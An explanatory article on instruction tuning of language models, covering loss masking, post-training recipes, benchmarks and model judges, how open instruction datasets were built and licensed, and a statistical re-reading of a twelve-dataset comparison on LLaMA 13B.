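# Open instruction-tuning datasets: what each adds to a model's skills, and what preference judgements miss

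## What is instruction tuning, and how are its results measured?

Instruction tuning is a stage in training a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other AI assistants. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of raw text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. In instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model further on pairs of requests and desired answers, until it responds to a request instead of continuing it. A collection of such pairs is an instruction-tuning dataset. People wrote some of the public datasets by hand and researchers converted others from older test collections, but language models generated most of them.

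### What a base model does with a request

Before instruction tuning, a language model may continue the text of a request instead of answering it. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which might be followed by a recipe on one web page but, in a list of requests, is likely to be followed by a line such as "Give me a recipe for cake". Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave another example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 might set out the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were text on a random web page. It might also produce more phrases like the request, Fortune (2022) reported. This happens because the model was trained to predict the next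 token of a web page, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced the tuned model InstructGPT.

Hewitt and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, using another language model to pick the better answer, so equal quality would give each side a 50% win rate. Meta's Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of the time as a base model, and OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, won 4.7%. Yet the base models could already match answers to requests. When the researchers drew two requests at random, base Llama-2-7B gave a request's own answer a higher probability than the other request's answer in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the tuned version. Base models seem to fail because they give some string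 that isn't an answer a higher probability than either. Consistent with this, training Llama-2-7B on 1,030 answers with the requests deleted raised its win rate to 43.3%.

Developers now often include instruction data in pretraining, so a recent base model may follow requests better than these did (nobody had deliberately added such data to this OLMo model, and its results were similar). The win rate comes from a judge with no answer key, so the rise from 2.4% to 43.3% shows that the outputs looked more like good answers but does not establish that they were correct.

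A base model's skills are easier to see when the prompt contains a few solved examples, because the natural continuation is then another solution. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, says that its larger base model scored 92.6% on grade-school mathematics after eight such examples, before any post-training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes its tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and notes that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. How well that description fits other datasets and skills has to be tested.

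### The chat format and the loss

Datasets come in many layouts, so the first step is to convert them all to one. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), which compares twelve public datasets, turns every example into a conversation. Special tokens mark the start of the user's turn, the start of the assistant's turn, and the end of each answer. When the model is in use, the software places the user's message between the first two markers, lets the model continue, and stops it when it produces the closing marker. The wording of the markers hardly matters. Hewitt and colleagues replaced the role names with the letters A and B and reached the same conclusions.

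Training then works much as pretraining did, by next-token prediction, with one change. The loss, the number that training pushes down, counts only the assistant's tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{j} m_j \,\log p(t_j \mid t_{<j}), \qquad m_j = 1 \text{ if } t_j \text{ is in the answer, otherwise } 0$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the token. The zeros and ones form the mask.

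Suppose a training example pairs the request "Name the capital of France." with the answer "Paris." In a simple split, the sequence has eleven tokens: the user marker, six for the request and its full stop, the assistant marker, "Paris", a full stop, and the closing marker. Only the last three count towards the loss. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. A training step adjusts the model's weights to raise those three probabilities. The eight earlier tokens still affect the result because the model uses them to predict "Paris", but its predictions of those tokens are left out of the loss. Including the closing marker teaches the model to stop. During training, the model predicts each token from the dataset's earlier tokens, not its own predictions, so it predicts the full stop after "Paris" even if it would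 have chosen "Lyon".

The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If the dataset had answered "Lyon", training would have made "Lyon" more likely. Training raises the probability of an answer's tone and layout in the same way as its content. The formula also doesn't correct for length. Each answer token adds one term, so long answers supply most of the training signal. Average answer length differed about fifteenfold across the datasets that Wang and colleagues compared.

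Masking the request during training is conventional, and the usual reason for it is plausible. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), loss on the prompt wastes the training signal and may lead the model to memorise prompts. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats the mask as one choice of weights, 0 for request tokens and 1 for answer tokens, and proposes intermediate weights. In a controlled comparison in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), with the same model and the same 30,000 examples, the average score was slightly higher without the mask (39.4) than with it (38.7). The gap is small and comes from one setting, and the starting model was already instruction-tuned.

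When a conversation has several turns, developers must also choose which assistant turns count toward the training loss. Wang and colleagues counted all of them. For its multi-turn chat data, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) counts only the last one, because the developers let some earlier turns contain weaker answers so that the model would learn to recover from them.

### Where the step stands in post-training

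Instruction tuning is usually the first stage of post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. This pattern dates from InstructGPT, for which Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with written answers. They then trained a second model to predict which outputs people would prefer, and used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce outputs that the second scored highly.

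*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes an open three-stage training process and reports scores after each stage. Instruction tuning was followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning that gave a reward only when a program verified that the answer was correct. For the model with 8 billion parameters, DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test scored by a model judge, from 12.4% to 33.5%. It also raised the score for grade-school mathematics from 76.2% to 84.3%, but left recall of facts on the PopQA test at 29.3% and lowered the coding score from 86.2% to 83.9%.

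Reinforcement learning has since become the largest part of many recipes. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers trace the change to DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, after which DPO faded from the leading recipes and instruction tuning served mainly as a "cold start" for reinforcement learning. The Reflection team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical newer recipe. A short SFT phase sets the format of answers and tool calls and gives the model some initial reasoning habits, then reinforcement learning does the rest of the skills training. Some models still have a large SFT phase. The first of Nemotron 3 Ultra's two SFT stages used 204,800 packed sequences of 294,912 tokens each, or roughly 60 billion tokens.

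In 2026 several developers added a merging step. They train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics or coding, each with its own instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and then combine them by on-policy distillation. The general model (the student) generates its own answer, the relevant specialist (the teacher) assigns probabilities to the tokens in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten teachers, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter model in *IronLLM* (2026) went through general SFT, specialist training and distillation.

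This differs from instruction tuning on distilled data, where a stronger model writes the answers and the student copies them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* says the model's developers wanted more than copying because a student trained only on a teacher's text gets no guidance about the situations its own mistakes lead to. Other developers still use distillation. According to Interconnects, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 merges three specialists midway through training by instruction tuning on their written solutions, then finishes with a round of reinforcement learning.

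The score of a finished 2026 model therefore reflects the combined effects of several training stages. To measure what an instruction dataset contributes, researchers have to keep the base model and the rest of the training fixed and change only the data.

### Benchmarks, model judges and human comparisons

Researchers commonly compare the resulting models in three ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a program scores against known answers or by running tests. A model judge is a language model that, in place of a person, grades answers or picks the better of two answers to the same request. In a human comparison, people pick the better answer. Comparisons by model judges and by people are both preference evaluations. They have no answer key, and researchers usually report them as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats that of a fixed reference model.

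Nine tests recur in papers on instruction data. Wang and colleagues used all of them except IFEval, which Lambert and colleagues used.

| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level | Share correct |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems | Share with the right final number |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 difficult tasks in general reasoning | Share correct |
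| TyDiQA | Questions in 11 varied languages, usually with a passage that holds the answer | Word overlap with the reference answer (F1) |
| HumanEval | 164 Python functions to complete from a description | Share that pass tests (pass@1, pass@10) |
| IFEval | Requests with checkable constraints of 25 types, such as an exact number of paragraphs | Share obeyed |
| ToxiGen | Prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups | Share of toxic outputs; lower is better |
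| TruthfulQA | About 800 questions that invite common misconceptions | Share both truthful and informative |
| AlpacaEval | 805 open-ended instructions | Win rate from a model judge |

HumanEval's two scores, pass@1 and pass@10, can differ widely for the same model. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. Researchers estimate it by sampling n programs, counting the c that pass, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 20 programs pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 76%. Pass@1 is closer to what a user gets from a single request, while pass@10 shows whether the model can solve the problem at all when given several tries.

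Benchmark scores also depend on how researchers prompt the model. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on GSM8K problems with eight solved examples in the prompt. GPT-4 got 92.5% right when the examples included a chain of thought (the intermediate steps written out before the final answer) and 35.0% when they gave only the answers. Two published scores on the same test are comparable only if the prompts match. ToxiGen and TruthfulQA scores also depend on the trained classifiers that decide what counts as toxic or truthful. Both tests still count as benchmarks here because the classifier judges each output against a fixed criterion rather than choosing between two outputs.

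For AlpacaEval, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each tuned model's answers with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in random order so that position would not affect the result. Their human evaluation used 332 instructions and 18 annotators, who were researchers or students. The annotators first marked whether each answer was acceptable on its own, then compared two answers and marked one as clearly or slightly more helpful, or called a tie.

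Preference evaluation exists because benchmarks leave out much of what people ask for. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted a sample of prompts from OpenAI's customers, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57% of them and classification 3.5%. Their main result, which scoring against an answer key could not have shown, was that people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. But a judge who sees only two answers may reward the one that reads better, and Wang and colleagues reported that the preferences of both people and models failed to reflect differences in ability that their benchmarks exposed.

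## Which open datasets exist, and how was each one made?

The request and the answer in an instruction-tuning example often come from different sources. A person may write the request and a model the answer, or a model may write both. The oldest public datasets reuse material that researchers had collected for other purposes. Later datasets increasingly use models, first to write the answers and then to write the requests as well.

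### Older tasks rewritten as instructions

Long before chat assistants, researchers had built many datasets that each covered one language task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or answering a question about a passage. Each item had an input and a correct answer but no instruction, because a model trained for only one task didn't need to be told what to do.

Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI, 2022) added written instructions to existing datasets. For each of about 1,600 tasks, contributors wrote a definition in plain language and added a few examples of right and wrong answers. Each training example combines the definition with one input from an existing dataset, and the original answer becomes the desired output.

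Google researchers built FLAN with templates. For each collection, they wrote several phrasings of a request, with blanks that a program fills from each item. The same film review can appear after "Is this review positive or negative?" in one example and before "Did the critic enjoy the film?" in another. The second version, FLAN v2 (2023), includes most of SuperNI's tasks and a group of datasets with chains of thought written by people. Wang and colleagues treated that group as a separate dataset called CoT.

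Reusing old collections provides many answers that somebody has already checked. But these collections were designed for automatic scoring, so the answers are usually a label, a name or a short phrase, and the requests are tasks that researchers knew how to score.

### Examples written by people

Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's 15,011 examples from scratch in 2023. Volunteers wrote OpenAssistant's messages on a website the same year. One volunteer wrote an opening request, others wrote alternative replies, and others continued from those replies, so each request grew into a tree of messages. A training conversation is one path through the tree. OpenAssistant covers many languages, and its answers are on average more than twice as long as Dolly's.

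LIMA (2023) is far smaller, with 1,000 training examples. The researchers chose three quarters of them from existing web material, mainly well-rated answers on the question site Stack Exchange, wikiHow articles and stories from a Reddit writing forum. They wrote most of the others themselves, in a consistent style. They thought a few well-chosen examples might be enough.

Writing examples by hand is slow, and the later hand-written datasets have stayed small. No Robots has 9,500 examples, written by expert workers across a broad range of categories.

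### Examples generated from seeds

Self-Instruct (2022) replaced most of the human writing with a loop:

1. People write 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and an example of it carried out.
2. A program puts eight instructions from the pool into a prompt, six by people and two by the model, and the model continues the list with new ones.
3. The model sorts each new instruction by whether it asks for a classification. For most instructions it then writes an input followed by an answer. For classifications it writes the label first and then an input to match, because otherwise most of the inputs would fit the same label.
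4. The program discards any instruction whose wording is too close to one already in the pool, adds the rest, and returns to step 2.

The model was the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning. Step 4 tests only for novelty, so a new question with a wrong answer passes. Unnatural Instructions uses a similar method, prompting the tuned OpenAI model Davinci-002 with three examples and asking for a fourth.

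Alpaca (2023), from Stanford, started from the same seeds but used Davinci-003, a stronger tuned model. It also simplified the loop, generating instructions in batches of twenty with one answer each. GPT4-Alpaca kept Alpaca's 52,002 requests and had GPT-4 write new answers. The two datasets therefore differ mainly in which model wrote the answers, and the average answer grew from 65 to 162 units.

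Models that continue a list of simple tasks tend to produce more simple tasks. Evol-Instruct (2023), the method behind the WizardLM models, addresses this by having a model rewrite existing requests in randomly chosen ways. The model may add a constraint, deepen the question, replace a general concept with a specific one, require more reasoning steps, or complicate the input with something like a table or code. For example, "Sort this list of names" might become "Sort this list by surname, keeping people with the same surname in their original order". Alternatively, the model writes a new request on a rarer topic in the same field. The procedure drops rewrites that add nothing or that the model fails to answer, and puts the rest through another round. Evol CodeAlpaca applies the method to code. It contains about 107,000 programming examples and appears in several later mixtures.

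### Conversations of real users

ShareGPT began as a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT and other chat models, so real users wrote the requests and models wrote the answers. Researchers first used the data to train a model called Vicuna, but never released that exact dataset. Wang and colleagues used a copy that others had reconstructed, split conversations of more than 2,048 tokens into pieces, and did no further filtering. Baize imitates this kind of data by having ChatGPT play both the user and the assistant. Its conversations have almost as many turns as ShareGPT's (3.1 against 3.2), but its answers are about a seventh as long.

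ShareGPT's users had not agreed to have their conversations used for training. WildChat's conversations came from people who consented to their collection in exchange for free access to OpenAI's chat models. Lambert and colleagues therefore used WildChat instead of ShareGPT in Tülu 3, keeping only the conversations in which GPT-4 wrote the answers.

The table gives the figures and licences that Wang and colleagues reported for the datasets from 2022 and 2023. They sampled 100,000 examples from each of FLAN v2 and CoT, both of which are larger.

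| Dataset | Source of requests | Source of answers | Examples | Average answer length | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperNI | Older tasks, new instructions | Older tasks | 96,913 | 39 | Apache 2.0 |
| FLAN v2 | Older tasks, templates | Older tasks | 100,000 | 31 | Apache 2.0 |
| CoT | Older tasks | People, with steps | 100,000 | 53 | Apache 2.0 |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | 15,011 | 91 | CC BY-SA 3.0 |
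| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Volunteers | 34,795 | 213 | Apache 2.0 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 82,439 | 29 | Apache 2.0 |
| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci-002 | Davinci-002 | 68,478 | 24 | MIT |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | Davinci-003 | 52,002 | 65 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | Davinci-003 | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 162 | Apache 2.0 |
| Code-Alpaca | Davinci-003 | Davinci-003 | 20,022 | 68 | Apache 2.0 |
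| Baize | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 210,311 | 53 | GPL 3.0 |
| ShareGPT | Real users | Various chat models | 168,864 | 358 | Apache 2.0 |

The paper doesn't state the unit of length, but it is probably tokens. An average ShareGPT example has 3.2 turns, each with a request of 71 units and an answer of 358, or about 1,370 units in total. If the units were words, that average would be around 1,800 tokens, which is implausibly close to the limit of 2,048.

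### Requests drawn from a tuned model

Magpie (2024) generates instruction data without seeds or user logs. It gives an instruction-tuned model with public weights only the opening of the chat format, up to the marker where a user's message would begin. The model continues the text with a plausible user request. Magpie then submits that request in the normal way and records the answer. Repeating this with random sampling produces as many different request-answer pairs as the available computing power allows, and further rounds on the same conversation produce follow-up questions.

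This works even if the model's developers masked requests during training, because the model still assigns probabilities to whatever might follow the user marker.

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes how Magpie labels its data after generating it. A judge model labels each request by task, clarity and difficulty, a separate model scores the answer, and a third checks the answer for safety. A curator can then keep only the clear requests with high-scoring answers.

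If a teacher model has memorised some of its training requests, a dataset made by Magpie's method could contain close copies of them, along with any restrictions on their use. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes prompting OLMo 2 the same way, with just the opening tokens of its chat format, to find out how much of its 939,000-example tuning set it had memorised.

### Sets aimed at one skill

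Code-Alpaca has 20,022 examples, made with the Alpaca procedure but restricted to programming. Restricting the subject makes repetition worse. For example, if a developer asks a model for a mathematics problem 100,000 times, many of the results will be near-duplicates.

The persona method varies prompts by writing them for different imaginary people. Lambert and colleagues took about 250,000 short descriptions of such people from Persona Hub, a public collection. They combined each description, such as "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks", with an instruction such as "create a coding problem", and GPT-4o wrote a problem to suit that person. GPT-4o also wrote step-by-step solutions to the mathematics problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python solutions to the coding problems. This produced about 220,000 examples in mathematics and 35,000 in coding.

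To create training data for precise instruction following, the researchers wrote 33 sample instructions by hand, covering the 25 types of constraint in IFEval. They then gave GPT-4o a persona and one of these samples at a time and had it write a similar instruction, producing 29,980 examples. The training data therefore covers the same constraint types as the benchmark, which matters when interpreting IFEval scores.

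For some of these skills, a program can check the answers, a step that Self-Instruct lacked. The Allen Institute for AI built new persona examples with verifiable constraints for its reasoning model, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a program tested every answer and kept only those that met the constraints. For one Python set, a model wrote up to 16 solutions per problem, GPT-4.1 wrote tests, and the developers used the tests to filter the solutions, though faulty tests could let wrong solutions through or reject correct ones.

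### Reasoning traces and agent records

Since 2025 much of the new data has come from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers save the whole text, trace and answer together, as the desired output. An invented request shows how different the training targets can be. Suppose the user asks how many minutes there are in two and a half hours:

| Family | Answer in that style |
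|---|---|
| Converted older task | 150 |
| Log of a chat model | There are 150 minutes in two and a half hours. To convert hours to minutes, multiply by 60: 2.5 × 60 = 150. Let me know if you'd like help with any other conversions! |
| Reasoning trace | The user wants minutes. One hour is 60 minutes, so two hours are 120, and half an hour is 30. That gives 150. Let me check it another way: 2.5 × 60 = 150. Both agree. *Final answer:* 150 minutes. |

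All three are correct, but the first gives a model only one number to learn from, while the last gives it a calculation and a check. A model would also learn a different answer length from each.

OpenThoughts3 (2025) is a widely reused set of reasoning traces. Its questions cover mathematics, coding and science, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with public weights, wrote the traces. Each mathematics question appears 16 times with different traces. The original set capped answers at 16,000 tokens, so some stopped midway. *Olmo 3* reports that its developers regenerated the incomplete answers for their own mixture with a cap of 32,000 tokens and discarded any that still didn't finish. That left 752,997 mathematics examples, or about 47,000 different questions if each appears 16 times.

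NVIDIA publishes its post-training data under the name Nemotron. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the sets. Nemotron-Post-Training-Dataset-v1 includes user requests from a log of conversations with chat models and problems from four programming-contest sites, with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and critiques by QwQ-32B. Nemotron-Terminal-Corpus is for training agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools, to work at a computer's command line. It contains programming problems, along with reported faults and code from GitHub.

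An agent record, or trajectory, alternates between the model's reasoning, a call to a tool such as a search engine, and the tool's output. Developers mask the output during training so that the model learns to make the call, not to invent the result. *Olmo 3* describes two ways of producing these records. In the first, an agent based on a GPT model answers questions with real tools, which gave 22,600 records of searching scientific papers and 6,600 of searching the web. In the second, GPT models write the entire record, including the user's request and the tool's supposed output. This gave 200,000 records covering 42,600 functions, while the records made with real tools cover only 11. The simulated records are simpler, with only 24% involving several tool steps for one request, compared with 76% of the web search records. The simulated records may also lack some of the errors that real tools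 can return.

Traces and agent records are very long. In the mixture Chang and colleagues used, about 6,900 tokens per example count towards the loss in mathematics and 9,700 in agentic coding, compared with 2,100 in general chat.

### The large mixtures of 2024 to 2026

Developers now usually train a general assistant on a combination of many of these datasets, and they often publish the combination under its own name. The percentages below come from counts published by the developers or by Djuhera and colleagues.

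| Mixture | Examples | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 939,344 | 36% mathematics, 15% code, 12% general chat, 12% safety, 11% knowledge tasks, 11% multilingual, 3% precise instructions |
| SmolTalk | 1,043,917 | 40% Magpie conversations, 15% mathematics, 9% summarising, 9% from the general set OpenHermes 2.5, 8% rewriting, 7% function calls, 12% other |
| Dolci Think | 2,268,468 | 38% mathematics, 30% code, 20% chat and precise instructions, 4% science, 4% safety, 4% multilingual |
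| Dolci Instruct | 2,152,112 | 22% puzzles and checkable reasoning, 21% chat and precise instructions, 15% code, 13% mathematics, 11% tool use, 18% other |
| Rufus-Air | 9,014,929 | 40% general agent tasks, 18% chat, 15% science and related subjects, 13% mathematics, 9% code, 6% agentic coding |

Almost a third of the examples in Tülu 3 come from the persona method. The mixture also contains FLAN v2, OpenAssistant, No Robots and WildChat, so it includes most of the families above. Lambert and colleagues generally kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model had written it. They used GPT-4o to write a new answer if there was none or only one from a weaker model.

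Hugging Face built SmolTalk for its small SmolLM2 models. Its largest part is a set of three-turn conversations made with Magpie. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generated the parts for summarising, rewriting and following constraints. Djuhera and colleagues found that 70% of SmolTalk's examples have more than one turn, compared with less than 5% of Tülu 3's.

The researchers also had a judge model label every example in SmolTalk and Tülu 3. Mathematics sources make up about 15% of SmolTalk, but the judge classed 23% of the mixture as mathematics, because the Magpie conversations include mathematics too. In Tülu 3, it rated 28% of requests for advice as poor or very poor, meaning unclear or lacking context, compared with under 1% of mathematics requests. In a check of 100 examples from a combination of the two mixtures, the judge's quality ratings matched the researchers' own 91% of the time.

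Dolci is the Allen Institute's successor to Tülu 3, made for the Olmo 3 models. The Think version trains models that reason at length, and its reasoning traces come mostly from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For the Instruct version, which is meant for quick replies, the developers deleted the reasoning traces from OpenThoughts3's science examples and kept the final answers. They also replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. The developers filtered both versions for unwanted traits that a student model can pick up from its teachers. According to *Olmo 3*, they removed answers that mentioned other AI companies, repeated themselves excessively, or contained too many Chinese characters or Chinese political values in the reasoning.

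Amazon's Rufus-Air mixture combines 17 public datasets, whose answers Chang and colleagues left unchanged. Agent tasks make up 40% of its examples but only 14% of the tokens that count towards the loss, while mathematics makes up 13% of the examples and 29% of those tokens.

### Licences and teachers' terms of use

Most of these datasets carry permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, MIT or CC BY 4.0, which allow commercial use. But a publisher can license only the rights it holds. If a model wrote the answers, the terms of that model's provider may also restrict their use.

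OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Stanford cited OpenAI's rule as one reason for limiting Alpaca to non-commercial use. Licences for models with public weights vary. Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibited using the model's output to improve other language models, but since Llama 3.1 Meta has allowed this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly permits distillation.

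Such terms are a contract with whoever generated the answers. It is less clear whether they also bind someone who later downloads the dataset, and a company that wants to sell an assistant may prefer to avoid the risk. The licence label on a dataset doesn't settle the question. Wang and colleagues list GPT4-Alpaca under Apache 2.0, although its requests come from Alpaca, which is non-commercial, and its answers come from GPT-4. They also list ShareGPT under Apache 2.0, but Lambert and colleagues judged its legal provenance "questionable" and traced the parts of other collections to remove ShareGPT material from them. Two years later, the sources of Rufus-Air included a tool-use dataset that was derived from ShareGPT conversations and also labelled Apache 2.0.

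A dataset can also have a stricter licence than the model that generated it. AM-Thinking-v1, a reasoning model, has an Apache 2.0 licence, but the dataset of its answers is limited to research use, according to the dataset's page. It is the only one of the 17 datasets in Rufus-Air without a permissive licence, so anyone rebuilding the mixture for a commercial product would need to drop it or get permission.

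Choosing a different teacher model can reduce the risk. Tülu 3 relied on GPT-4o and Claude for its new answers, whereas all the teachers that Chang and colleagues name have public weights. Dolci's developers excluded sources with non-commercial or unclear licences, but they still used GPT-4.1 to write answers for the Instruct version and GPT-5 for some of its tool-use records.

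## What does each dataset do to the same base model?

In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Meta's base model LLaMA 13B on each of the twelve datasets from 2022 and 2023 listed above, and gave every copy the same tests. They updated all of the model's weights, went through each dataset twice, and used the same learning rate and maximum length of 2,048 tokens for every dataset.

The copies of the base model were trained on different amounts of data. Baize has 14 times as many examples as Dolly, so the copy trained on Baize also took many more training steps. Each score therefore reflects a dataset's size as well as its content.

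### Twelve datasets on LLaMA 13B

The prompts contained eight solved examples with chains of thought for GSM8K, three for BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), one example for TyDiQA and none for the other tests. All scores are percentages.

| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval pass@10 | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | 16.2 |
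| SuperNI | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| CoT | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 12.8 |
| FLAN v2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 9.0 |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 12.9 |
| OpenAssistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 16.1 |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 8.7 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 46.4 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 40.9 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 14.6 |
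| Code-Alpaca | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 21.3 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 15.1 |
| Baize | 43.7 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 33.6 | 28.7 | 15.1 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 16.1 |

No dataset gave the best score on every test. Training on CoT, the set with human-written reasoning steps, raised the GSM8K score from 14.5 to 40.0. FLAN v2 gave the best MMLU score, 50.6 compared with 42.3 for the base model, but lowered HumanEval pass@10 from 28.6 to 16.8. SuperNI, which like FLAN v2 consists of older tasks with short answers, raised the MMLU and TyDiQA scores but more than halved pass@10. Self-Instruct lowered the score on every test. Wang and colleagues suspect that its data is of low quality because an untuned model wrote it.

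Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca share the same requests, so comparing them is the cleanest comparison in the table. Replacing Davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's raised GSM8K by 7 points and pass@10 by 6.7, but lowered TyDiQA by 7.6.

In the coding results, only Code-Alpaca raised pass@1 above the base model's 16.2, while GPT4-Alpaca had the highest pass@10. For pass@10, the researchers sampled programs at a higher temperature, which makes a model's attempts more varied. Training on GPT4-Alpaca made the model more likely to solve a problem at least once in ten such attempts, but its pass@1 was slightly below the base model's.

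### Forgetting, or a change of format?

Tuning on six of the twelve datasets lowered the base model's GSM8K score, and tuning on eight lowered its TyDiQA score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, the loss of an ability the base model had. They suggest that training on these datasets erodes chain-of-thought reasoning and multilingual ability, because many of them contain few or no chains of thought and little text in languages other than English.

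Their fuller results suggest another cause for some of the drops. SuperNI's score of 4.5 on BBH comes from prompts that ask for a chain of thought. To score these responses, a program looks for the phrase "So the answer is" and takes the next word. If the phrase is missing, it treats the whole response as the answer. The researchers also ran BBH with prompts that ask for the answer alone, and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the same datasets. The smaller model tuned on SuperNI scored 3.3 with chains of thought and 37.4 without them, above its base model's 32.2. It could evidently still do the tasks when it wasn't asked to write out its reasoning. The 13B model tuned on ShareGPT, which has long answers, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 40.4 with chains of thought and 23.1 without.

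A mismatch of format can't explain everything, since the 13B model tuned on SuperNI scored only 9.4 even when asked for bare answers.

The TyDiQA scores are open to a similar doubt because they depend on word overlap. Suppose the reference answer has two words and a model replies with a correct sentence of twenty words that includes both. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 10%, so its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 18%. A model that has learned to answer in full sentences will therefore lose points even if it understands the passage as well as before. This may explain most of the fall from 43.2 to 23.5 after training on GPT4-Alpaca. Training on OpenAssistant also lowered the score, to 33.4. That dataset contains many languages, so a lack of multilingual data is a poor explanation for the drop, while long answers are a plausible one. Rescoring the models after asking for answers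 of a few words would help show how much of each drop comes from answer length.

### Which differences are larger than chance?

To save time, Wang and colleagues tested GSM8K on 200 randomly chosen questions out of 1,319. A different 200 would have given somewhat different scores. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

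For CoT's 40%, this is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 47%. The base model's 14.5% has a standard error of 2.5 points. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, so for CoT and the base model it is 4.3 points. These are the six largest changes in GSM8K:

| Training data | Change from base model | Standard error of the change | Change ÷ standard error |
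|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | +25.5 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| ShareGPT | +12.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| SuperNI | −10.5 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Unnatural Instructions | −6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| FLAN v2 | +5.5 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Alpaca | −5.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

The usual threshold for a single comparison is a ratio of 2. With twelve comparisons, one could easily exceed 2 by chance, so a stricter threshold is about 2.9. CoT, ShareGPT and SuperNI exceed this stricter threshold. The losses from Alpaca, Baize and Self-Instruct, which are part of the evidence for forgetting, could be due to chance.

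The calculation overstates the error of a difference in one respect, because models that answer the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong. But it also leaves out the randomness of training, which makes the true error larger. The effects of CoT and SuperNI recur in the smaller 7B model, where CoT raised the GSM8K score from 10.0 to 27.5 and SuperNI lowered it to 4.5. ShareGPT raised the larger model's score by 12.5 points but left the 7B model's at 9.5, so the dataset does not dependably improve GSM8K scores.

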